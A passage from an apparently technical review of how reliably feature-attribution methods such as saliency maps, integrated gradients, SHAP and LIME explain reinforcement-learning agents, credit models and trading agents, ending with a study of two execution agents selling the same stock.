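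The toy policy shows the same effect. Suppose urgency is 0.9, cheapness is 0.05 and the baseline is zero for both:

| Weights on urgency and cheapness | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.72 and 0.02 |
| Random: −0.5 and 0.7 | −0.5 and 0.7 | −0.45 and 0.035 |

Urgency has by far the largest integrated gradient in absolute size in both rows, simply because it is far from its baseline, even though the ranking of the gradients themselves changes between the rows. Anyone who charts the absolute size of integrated gradients for a trading agent should therefore draw the same chart for an untrained copy of the network.

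Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome of the test depends on the data as well as the method. They built images that each contained two objects and trained networks to label each image by one of them. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on these tasks. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation but does not justify skipping the test.

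The test is weak in any case, because an attribution that always reversed the correct ranking would change with the weights and so would pass.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the test to agents that play four video games, using 1,000 states from each. Most perturbation methods passed. The main exception was the method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the weights of the output layer. Those weights turn the network's internal signals into a separate Q-value for each action, so a map that depends little on them can hardly explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

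Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the formula, which adds up the changes in all the Q-values. When they scored only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. For a trading agent with Q-values, this is a good reason to distrust a score that adds up the changes for every order the agent could place.

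### Removing the inputs that rank highest

If an attribution has found the inputs that matter most, hiding them should change the output more than hiding other inputs. In the reverse test, the analyst hides every input and then restores them, starting with the highest-ranked, and the output should recover quickly.

Huber and colleagues used the reverse version. They covered the whole screen, uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time in the order the map gave, and recorded the chosen action's Q-value at each step. The score is the area under that curve, so a higher score means the Q-value recovered faster. They ran the test with both black and random noise as the cover, and included randomly generated maps for comparison. The table gives some average scores for Pac-Man. Occlusion, the simplest of their methods, covers one small patch at a time and measures how far the Q-value falls.

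| Map | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of occlusion did far better than chance with one type of covering and worse than chance with the other. No method did well on every variant of the test, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen ones that scored well on it.

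In two of the games, random maps beat every method on one measure, but only by 0.02 in each. Changing how occlusion and SARFA altered the image put both methods ahead of the random maps. The random maps' lead is therefore much weaker evidence against the methods than the reversal in the table.

Huber and colleagues argue that no method can identify "the most relevant input" in general, but that some methods work well for narrower questions. SARFA did best at finding what affected the choice between actions, and occlusion did best at finding what affected the forecast of reward. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. The score helps to forecast future reward, but a player can choose the right move without it. Huber and colleagues expect this distinction between choosing actions and forecasting reward to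 hold for agents without visual inputs, provided those agents choose from a list of actions. The same distinction applies to the execution agent. The price was prominent in its Q-values, but that did not show that the price affected the order.

Hiding inputs to test an attribution also creates states unlike any in training, as perturbation methods do. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measuring how much performance falls. This avoids the unfamiliar states but tests a new model. A retrained trading agent could recover the missing information from a correlated price, and the attribution would then look wrong even if it had described the original agent accurately.

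An attribution is also more likely to pass by chance when the agent has few inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, so a random ranking is very unlikely to begin with the right ones. The execution agent of Espana and colleagues has five inputs, so a random ranking would put the most influential one first a fifth of the time, and a pass in a single state would be weak evidence.

The removal test and the randomisation test can also give conflicting results. The 2024 technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that some methods perform well on other measures of quality even though their maps do not depend on the trained weights. A firm that reports only one test may have chosen it because its method passes.

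### Planting a known cause

When there is no correct answer to check an attribution against, a tester can build a task that has one. Yona and Greenfeld did this with images of two objects. In one set, each image contained a digit and a shape, and the label depended on only one of them. The saliency maps highlighted the digit for a network trained to recognise digits and the shape for a network trained to recognise shapes. This is some of the best evidence in favour of attributions, since a method that only traced outlines would have highlighted both objects.

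Such a test works only if the network uses the planted cause. Near-perfect accuracy can establish this when nothing else in the image predicts the label. Huber and colleagues doubted that the test could be applied to agents. An agent has no labelled dataset to alter, and it is unclear how its long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature.

A later experiment comes close to solving this problem by controlling the reward. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball affected the reward. In another, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. They trained 50 agents on each version and measured the share of the attribution that fell on each ball. More of the attribution fell on the first ball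 for agents trained on the first version, and on the second ball for agents trained on the other.

Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of the attribution, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball still sometimes went for it, and it still received part of the attribution, which a developer would not have expected from the rewards alone.

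These shares are averages over 50 screens, so they support statements about an agent's general policy more than about a particular move.

A developer with a market simulator could plant a cause in a similar way, by adding an input that reveals the next price move. If the trained agent earned more than any agent could without that input, it would have to be using the input, and a faithful attribution would have to reflect that. Passing this test would show that the attribution method can find a strong, simple cause, which is easier than separating several weak signals in real prices.

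### Changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the conclusions researchers had drawn from saliency maps of agents. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. The 43 claims without such evidence included Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to one opponent.

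Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this type on agents they had trained. They used rebuilt versions of two games, in which they could move objects and change the displayed score directly. Altering pixels, as most saliency methods do, can produce pictures that the game would never show.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a gap through the wall, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at such gaps. If so, the highlighting should follow the gap when the wall moves sideways. Instead, moving the wall left weakened the highlighting, and moving it right strengthened it. Reflecting the whole scene also changed the highlighting. The agent had evidently not learned to aim at gaps in general.

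In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Across three saliency methods, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29.

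The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues formed this impression themselves from watching the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero for all five.

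These experiments refute the explanations more clearly than they refute the maps. As Huber and colleagues point out, a wrong hypothesis may come from a faulty map or from a person who misread an accurate one. Tampering with the score did harm the agent's play in Amidar, so the maps correctly identified the score as an influence, but they couldn't show how it affected the agent. In Breakout, the network may have learned to respond to gaps on only one side of the screen, in which case a faithful map should change when the wall moves.

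Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour and then testing the resulting ideas by experiment. One of the three exceptions in their survey shows how this can work. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, which was evidence that it had memorised positions.

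More recently, Beylier and colleagues made a similar check on Breakout, comparing ten agents from each of four training algorithms. About 60% of the attribution fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents almost completely failed, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which affected a similar number of pixels, did not harm performance for any of the four algorithms.

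Algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that reliance on the bricks caused the failure. A further experiment makes that explanation more likely. DQN stores past experience and reuses it in training. When Beylier and colleagues shrank this store, the bricks' share of the attribution fell from about 60% to about 25%, and the agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers trained only three agents per setting. Still, the attributions indicated a weakness that the agents' ordinary scores did not, which a trading firm might find useful.

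### Comparing methods with one another

An analyst who does not know the true cause of a decision may compute several attributions and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were mainly concerned when methods differed on the top inputs, their ranking or their signs. Most did not compare the attribution values themselves, because LIME's slopes and Shapley values measure different things.

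Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods disagree by applying six of them, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models of tabular data, text and images. For a neural network that assessed criminal defendants using seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

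Some of the apparent agreement between methods arises because there are few inputs. Krishna and colleagues report that methods agreed somewhat more on which inputs belonged in the top five than on their order. With only seven inputs, any two lists of five share at least three, and two random lists share about 3.6 on average, or 71%.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, although nothing in the exercise showed it to be more faithful. Research reviewed in the same paper shows that whoever supplies an explanation can make it misleading, so a firm that buys an agent has reason to compute its own explanations.

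Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the toy policy at its cap, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave three different results, each correct by its own definition. This causes difficulty in practice because report writers may call all three "importance". Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, because similar methods can share a fault.

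*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. That could make a model easier to describe, but because the training would produce the agreement, it could no longer serve as independent confirmation of the explanations.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with four methods: gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, perturbation saliency, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. The absolute attributions differed greatly between methods. In the Pong experiments, all except LRP assigned more than 60% of the attribution to the background. But all four showed the same preferences between the two balls and the same reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on bricks.

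The agreement was only partial in a separate experiment, in which a simulated arm had to press coloured buttons. LRP gave the buttons significantly more weight if they had moved around during training. Gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method partly because its maps were sharper and concentrated on objects. That reason relies on how plausible the maps look, but a network may really be responding to the background. They also found that doubling the size of the ball increased its share of the attribution even before training. It is therefore safer to compare agents using the same inputs and method than to rely on absolute shares. For example, the finding that time matters more to one agent than to another could hold under a different method even if the figure of 40% for time's share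 of the decision would not.

A single method can also produce conflicting rankings when a firm retrains its agent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with strongly correlated inputs, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two training runs produce equally good agents, one relying mainly on the opening price and the other on the closing price. Faithful rankings would put a different price first for each agent, but stability requires the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two prices unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

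The proof, which a computer has checked, applies to any type of model that has such equally good alternatives. The paper's partial remedy is to average attributions over many trained models. The average is more stable but treats the correlated inputs as roughly equal. It also describes the whole collection of models, so it could be wrong about the one agent a firm has chosen for trading.

### An impossibility theorem

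In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit that applies even to a single model with a single input. Suppose an agent orders *f*(*x*) thousand shares when cheapness is *x*, with *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. The price is now at its cheapest (*x* = 1), and the baseline is 0. Any complete method, meaning one whose attributions add up to the change in output, must give cheapness an attribution of 1, since there is no other input.

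Two different agents fit this description. One orders *x* thousand shares, so its order grows steadily as the price falls. The other's order rises to 2,000 shares at *x* = 0.8, then falls to 1,000 at *x* = 1. If a slightly higher price lowers *x* from 1 to 0.95, the first agent cuts its order to 950 shares and the second raises its order to 1,250. The attribution is 1 for both agents, so a client can't learn from it whether a slightly worse price would have meant a smaller order.

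The theorem extends this to many inputs. It concerns a person who wants to know how the output behaves when one input varies within a small range around its actual value, and who must choose between two possible behaviours using only the attribution. It has four conditions:

- The method is complete. (If there are several baselines, its attributions add up to the difference from their average output.)
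- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

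Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on both. The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, which are complete and linear, but not plain gradients or LIME, which are not complete.

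Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions fail outside the worst case covered by the theorem. This matters because training produces some functions far more often than others, and attributions might have worked well for those. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong about the direction of a small change in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responds to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to chance in almost every experiment.

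Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was reliable on the image data. Trading agents with a handful of numerical inputs are closer to the tabular case, where the learned functions may be simpler. This gives some reason to expect gradients to work on such agents, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients always work for one task, detecting whether a sufficiently small change in an input affects the output. By that standard, the zero gradient at the toy policy's cap was correct, because a slight change in urgency or cheapness would not alter the order.

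An analyst with a precise question about a model can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input can move the output by at least 0.01, and the output never changes by more than the input does. By their formula, five randomly chosen runs have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms.

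If ten inputs can change together, the same approach needs about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Those runs would take about 80 million multiplications on a network the size of Espana and colleagues', which is little work for an ordinary computer. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Nobody could search every combination of the 142 inputs to Nasdaq's model, so the person asking would have to specify which changes matter.

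## Reliability in credit, forecasting and portfolio models

In finance, researchers have tested attributions mostly on models that decide loan applications. One practical motive is US law, which requires a lender that rejects an applicant to disclose its principal reasons, usually no more than four. A lender that uses a complex model therefore needs a reliable way to identify those reasons. There is less evidence on models that forecast prices or choose portfolios, and less still on reinforcement-learning trading agents.

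### Four reasons for refusing a loan

The main independent evaluation comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) asked five companies to explain the same set of credit models, and ran four open-source tools themselves. The models were trained on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and ranged from a logistic regression with few inputs to a complex model with hundreds. Each tool had to name the four inputs behind each of 3,000 rejections, defined as applicants with a predicted chance of default above 10%.

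Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the rejection, the model should usually reject this similar applicant too. In the second, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured the change in the predicted chance of default. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs. The table gives average results for the complex models.

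| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar applicants the model accepted | Change in predicted chance of default | Rejected applicants the model then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The tools in the first row clearly identified inputs that affected the models' predictions. They also passed a harder test in which Blattner and colleagues instead changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones and found a smaller effect. LIME did barely better than chance, and the changes it suggested made the average applicant look slightly riskier.

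But SHAP did not always do well. Two other tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and with the weaker of these the model accepted 24% of similar applicants. An input that strongly favours the applicant can top such a list, although it cannot be a reason for rejection. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked inputs by absolute size, which probably explains some of LIME's poor result, but not all of it, because even the best LIME tool scored 20%. The same mistake is easy to make with a trading agent, because a chart of absolute attributions for a purchase may rank first the input that did most to reduce it.

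LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Changing the inputs it identified cut the predicted chance of default by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values. LIME fits a linear approximation, which suits a model that is already close to linear. So a firm that has checked LIME on a simple pricing model has little reason to assume it will work on a deep network.

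The tools also differed in which inputs they identified. On average, two SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four inputs for the logistic regression, but only 1.3 for the complex models. Much of this difference involved near-duplicates, such as two measures of a borrower's monthly balances. When Blattner and colleagues sorted the inputs into 14 categories, the overlap rose by a little less than one input. They suggest that explaining groups of related inputs could be more useful than explaining single inputs, though they did not test this directly. For a trading agent, "recent prices" may be a more dependable explanation than "the opening price two days ago".

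Even the best tools could only beat random and correlated alternatives. Blattner and colleagues had no known correct answer, so they could not establish that the four named inputs were the most important.

### Repeating the explanation and retraining the model

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices to measure this variation and tried them on credit-risk data. Low variation does not make a method reliable, because it can repeat the same error on every run. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) found that repeated LIME explanations of a credit model with 100 inputs looked very similar, but still judged the method unreliable when many inputs are correlated.

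Studies of stability can also reach opposite conclusions on the same data. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME the most stable of six methods on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP on every dataset tested, including German Credit. The two studies used different indices, so calling an explanation "stable" means little without specifying what changed between runs and how the results were compared.

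The stability of an explanation depends on the model as well as the explanation method. On German Credit, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* gave LIME a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest but 0.64 for LightGBM, which is also built from decision trees. Credit-scoring research reviewed in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP explanations also became less stable as one outcome became rarer in the data. In lending, the rare outcome is usually default. The equivalents in trading are crashes and sudden shortages of buyers or sellers, which are also the events a supervisor is most likely to ask about.

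Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports an experiment with 50 models trained on identical data from different random seeds. For 23% of pairs of inputs, the order of their SHAP scores was unstable across the models, and the least stable pair swapped places about half the time. When the seed also changed which cases were explained, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%. A fair comparison of retrained models must therefore use the same cases for every model.

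### Planted causes in time series

Researchers have also planted known causes in artificial time series to test whether attributions identify them. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) adds a short pattern to a background series and makes that pattern alone determine the correct label. The pattern appears at a random position each time, so a network can't succeed by always relying on the same time steps. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for building such tests, which previous studies had each written from scratch.

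The software handles data with several inputs at each time step, which is the normal case in trading. The attribution then has to find both the right input and the right moment. Suppose a network forecasts a price from two inputs over three time steps, and the planted cause is the volume at the second step. An attribution method might divide the forecast as follows:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
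|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Volume | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In a test that adds up each column, 80% of the attribution would fall at the right step and the method would score well. But only 40% goes to volume, and the largest single value is for the wrong input. A risk manager who used this attribution to look for a fault would check the price feed instead of the volume feed. Tests for trading models should therefore score the exact combination of input and time step, as well as each separately.

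Artificial series are also easier than real ones. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* uses, by design, a single pattern in one continuous stretch, whereas a real price signal may be faint and spread over many steps. In an order book, one large cancellation can change the best price, the volume on offer and the gap between buying and selling prices at once, so planting a cause in only one of them would create an impossible order book. A developer with a market simulator could avoid this by planting the cause in the behaviour of the simulated traders, for example by making sellers withdraw after a particular pattern of purchases. The order book would then stay consistent, and the developer would still know what drives the price.

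Some financial studies compare attributions with expert expectations. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain the output of FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. In a sentence about a company's strong earnings, the word "strong" received 0.95 of the 0.98 change from a neutral baseline. This agrees with intuition, which is evidence only of the attribution's plausibility. On faithfulness, Chen and Guo prove that a word that never lowers the score, whatever the surrounding words, cannot receive a negative Shapley value.

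### From the model's output to the portfolio's results

Investors care more about returns, risk and costs than about a network's output. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) therefore argue in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* that attributing a portfolio's weights to its inputs doesn't explain what matters most to an investor. An input can strongly influence the weights and still lose money.

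Liang and colleagues trained two models to trade 346 large US stocks, one built from decision trees and the other a small neural network. Both learned to choose positions that maximise the Sharpe ratio after costs, though neither used reinforcement learning. The inputs were 18 signals, most of which measured how far a stock had moved relative to what five common risk factors would predict. They retrained the models every year and tested them on the following year, from 2006 to 2024.

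Their method starts with SHAP values for each stock's weight on each day and follows the effects forward. Multiplying an input's contribution to a weight by the stock's next return gives its contribution to the portfolio's return. Comparing its contributions on successive days gives its effect on turnover, the share of the portfolio traded. For each input,

contribution to net return = contribution to gross return − *c* × contribution to turnover

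where *c* is the cost of trading, set at 0.05% of the amount traded. A further step combines the effects on average return and volatility into a contribution to the Sharpe ratio.

For example, an input might add 0.03% a day to returns before costs but also add daily turnover equal to 80% of the portfolio. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, the extra turnover costs 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.04% a day, so the input reduces net returns by 0.01% a day. An attribution to the weights would show only that the input was influential.

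Liang and colleagues found many such cases. In the neural network, 13 of the 18 inputs raised the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only six did so after costs. Two measures of a stock's latest and predicted unexplained return raised the ratio before costs but lowered it the most after costs. In the tree model, the estimate of a stock's long-run average level was one of the two main influences on the weights, yet it lowered the Sharpe ratio more than any other input, even before costs.

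In one of several checks on these numbers, they set different combinations of inputs to their average values, reran the models, and calculated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio itself. These values correlated with the original contributions at about 0.90 for the neural network and 0.76 for the tree model. This is good evidence that the shortcut describes how past performance depended on the inputs, because the check changed the inputs and measured the result.

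The contributions were much less certain. Liang and colleagues tested each input in each year and found a statistically significant effect on the net Sharpe ratio in 9.4% of cases for the tree model and 9.6% for the neural network. At their 5% threshold, about 5% of cases would pass by chance even if no input had any effect, so perhaps half of the significant results are noise.

An input's effect on turnover was very predictable from one year to the next, with a median correlation of 0.94 for the tree model and 0.99 for the neural network. Its effect on the net Sharpe ratio was much less predictable. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.22, and in a typical year only 56% of contributions kept the same sign.

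Liang and colleagues then used the contributions to adjust the portfolios without retraining the models. They strengthened inputs that had recently helped the net Sharpe ratio and weakened those that had harmed it. They tried four versions of this rule on each model. All eight combinations improved the result after costs, and seven of the improvements were statistically significant. The table shows the best version for each model.

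| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Average daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original | 1.305 | 0.575 | 26.7% |
| Neural network, adjusted | 1.153 | 0.825 | 13.0% |
| Tree model, original | 1.021 | 0.618 | 13.2% |
| Tree model, adjusted | 1.168 | 0.756 | 14.1% |

The neural network's improvement came entirely from trading less, since its performance before costs got worse. A simple rule that slowed all its trading by the same amount might have worked as well, and comparing the two would show how much the attributions added. The tree model's gain is more interesting because its turnover barely changed. Its best version averaged the adjustments from both models, which may have reduced the noise in each.

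### What carries over to trading agents

The lending study's comparison with random and closely correlated inputs would work for almost any model, but its scores do not apply to other models. Blattner and colleagues' test with similar applicants would also be too easy to pass with a small agent. The execution agent of Espana and colleagues has only five inputs, so two states that match on four of them are nearly identical. The agent would usually take the same action in both, whichever four inputs the tool had named.

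Lending models also have stronger patterns to learn from. Someone who has missed several payments is more likely to default, and the lender eventually finds out whether the borrower repaid. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, show how much weaker the patterns can be in trading. They used the PPO algorithm to train 100 agents with identical settings to choose 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks each day. From January 2025 to July 2026, investing equally in all the stocks and holding them returned 240%. The median agent returned 190%, close to the 189% median for random portfolios that traded about as often.

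A faithful attribution for one of these agents would explain why the network preferred certain stocks, but it could not show that the preference improved returns. An agent chosen at random beat a random portfolio before costs 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%). Two of the agents returned more than 1,000%, and their owner would probably have read their attributions as a convincing explanation of those returns.

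Weak signals probably also make attributions less stable, because more networks then fit the training data about equally well. Lin and colleagues did not report attributions, but five agents they trained from the same seed had returns that differed by as much as 390 percentage points. Fixing the seed was evidently not enough to reproduce an agent, so a firm should save the trained network if it expects to explain a trade later.

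The network's output can also differ from the trade. Lin and colleagues' network assigns a weight to all 103 stocks, but the trading system keeps only the 15 largest. An attribution for a discarded weight explains no trade. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in a weight can replace one stock with another. Lin and colleagues tested eight networks that imitated a simple trading rule. Adding the random noise normally used in training barely changed the portfolios' typical composition, but raised daily turnover from about 22% to 50%. An attribution that described the weights accurately could miss most of that trading.

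Finally, an agent's decision affects what it sees next. A lender's decision on one applicant doesn't alter the next applicant's credit history, but an order to buy changes the quantity left to buy. Suppose the toy agent starts with 10,000 shares to buy and, at each of three decisions, buys 60% of the shares it still needs. It then has 640 left to buy. If an error in one input lowers each order to 55%, it has 911 left, or 42% more. An attribution for any one of those orders would measure only the drop of five percentage points.

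Markets also change in response to the traders in them, and Liang and colleagues' yearly comparisons suggest that the value of an input can change sign within a year. Credit models face changing conditions too. Blattner and colleagues applied credit models to data from a different period and found that some tools could account for much of the shift in the models' predictions. That is encouraging for monitoring, but unlike traders, these models did not influence the data they later received.

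### What a direct test would measure

A limited search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that tests whether input attributions are faithful to a reinforcement-learning trading agent.

*AlphaQuanter* (2025) evaluates the faithfulness of a language model trained with reinforcement learning to trade stocks. The model looks up market information and writes out its reasoning. Three raters with doctoral-level training scored 50 samples on whether the model looked up the information it had identified as necessary, whether that information supported its main claims, and whether it avoided unnecessary searches. The trained model scored higher than two untrained alternatives on all three criteria. Raters can catch an invented fact this way, but they can't establish that the written reasons determined the trade, because a model could cite accurate evidence for a decision it would have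 made anyway.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) replaces a trading agent's policy with a readable linear one and compares their profits, but policies with similar profits may use different inputs. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) applies integrated gradients to an execution agent and concludes that it hardly uses the price, but shows this for only one illustrative training run. Lin and colleagues mention a companion paper that audits which interpretability findings about their 100 agents can be reproduced. That audit concerns components inside the network called "experts", so it too addresses a somewhat different question.

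A direct test would be to train several agents on the same data with different random seeds and compare their attributions on one fixed set of market states. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) did this for neural networks that plan delivery routes. Across four training runs, the attributions ranked the same stop first only about half the time. They ranked the same type of input first far more often, from about 63% of the time for some designs to 99% for others. Similar results for trading agents would support statements such as "the agent responds mainly to its own unfinished order" but not a detailed ranking of inputs.

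Four runs are too few for firm conclusions about trading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on video-game agents in which comparisons based on five runs per game were wrong more than half the time, showing an improvement from a change that added only random noise. The test results should also include the agreement expected by chance, which is considerable when an agent has only a few inputs.

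Agreement between agents, like agreement between methods, would not show that an explanation is faithful. To test that, the tester would need to change each agent's highest-ranked input by an amount that occurs in real markets, run the agent again, and record the change in the final order after any cut-offs or limits. The tester would then do the same with random and correlated inputs for comparison, as in the lending study. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of the removal test that measures the fall in the agent's performance. Trading performance is so noisy that the change in the order would be easier to measure, but a full test should include both.

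If two agents place different orders in the same state, faithful attributions may well differ. Different attributions are more informative when the agents place the same order. Changing the inputs would then show whether the agents reach that order in different ways or the attribution method is unreliable.

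## What an attribution to one trade leaves out

An attribution that passed the test just described would still cover only one decision by one agent in one state. It would leave out how other traders respond, what the agent does next, how it would behave in an unfamiliar market and, for some networks, what the agent has stored from earlier steps. Researchers have studied these gaps in trading agents, mostly by running the agents and measuring the results.

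### Two agents selling the same stock

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, by Christos Koulouris and Carlo Campajola, is mainly about two execution agents trading at once. Each agent must sell 100 shares in ten steps. The price starts at 10, and almost nothing moves it except the agents' sales. Each share that either agent sells lowers the price permanently by 0.001 and also takes 0.002 off the price that both agents get in that step.

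Each agent gains by selling before the other has pushed the price down, but if both rush, both do worse. Koulouris and Campajola compare the results with two benchmarks. An agent's cost here is how much less it receives than it would by selling all 100 shares at the starting price. The competitive benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could lower its cost by changing only its own schedule. Each agent sells about 19 shares in the first step and four in the last. In the cooperative benchmark, both agents sell ten shares at every step, which gives the pair the lowest total cost. The table applies the paper's price formulas to these schedules.

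| Schedule of agent A | Schedule of agent B | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Competitive | Even | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Competitive | Competitive | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The basic agents saw the current price, their own unsold shares and the time. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs for 10,000 practice runs each, and the pairs ended up close to the competitive benchmark. Integrated gradients of the chosen action's Q-value gave almost all the weight to unsold shares and time, and almost none to the price.

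The results suggest that an agent's rival influences how it sells, though a reader of that plot might conclude otherwise because the price is the agent's only evidence of what the rival is doing. An agent selling alone in this market would do best with the even schedule, yet these agents sold faster. Koulouris and Campajola infer that the agents probably learned about each other through the rewards they received in training. The rival's influence would then be in the network's weights and not in any input at the moment of the trade, so an attribution to the inputs couldn't show it.

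Koulouris and Campajola then redesigned the network so that the price fed directly into the Q-value and also adjusted how the network processed the other inputs. The attribution to price rose substantially, but most pairs still finished near the competitive benchmark.

A third version also received the earlier prices in the run and the agent's own past trades. In many pairs, both agents now had lower costs than in the competitive benchmark. During training, the share of runs with this result rose for most pairs and often stayed well above 25%, the level that random scatter around the benchmark would produce. The agents started near the competitive schedule, traded more slowly as their record of the run grew, and then had to speed up to finish. They never reached the cooperative benchmark, even with 60,000 practice runs.

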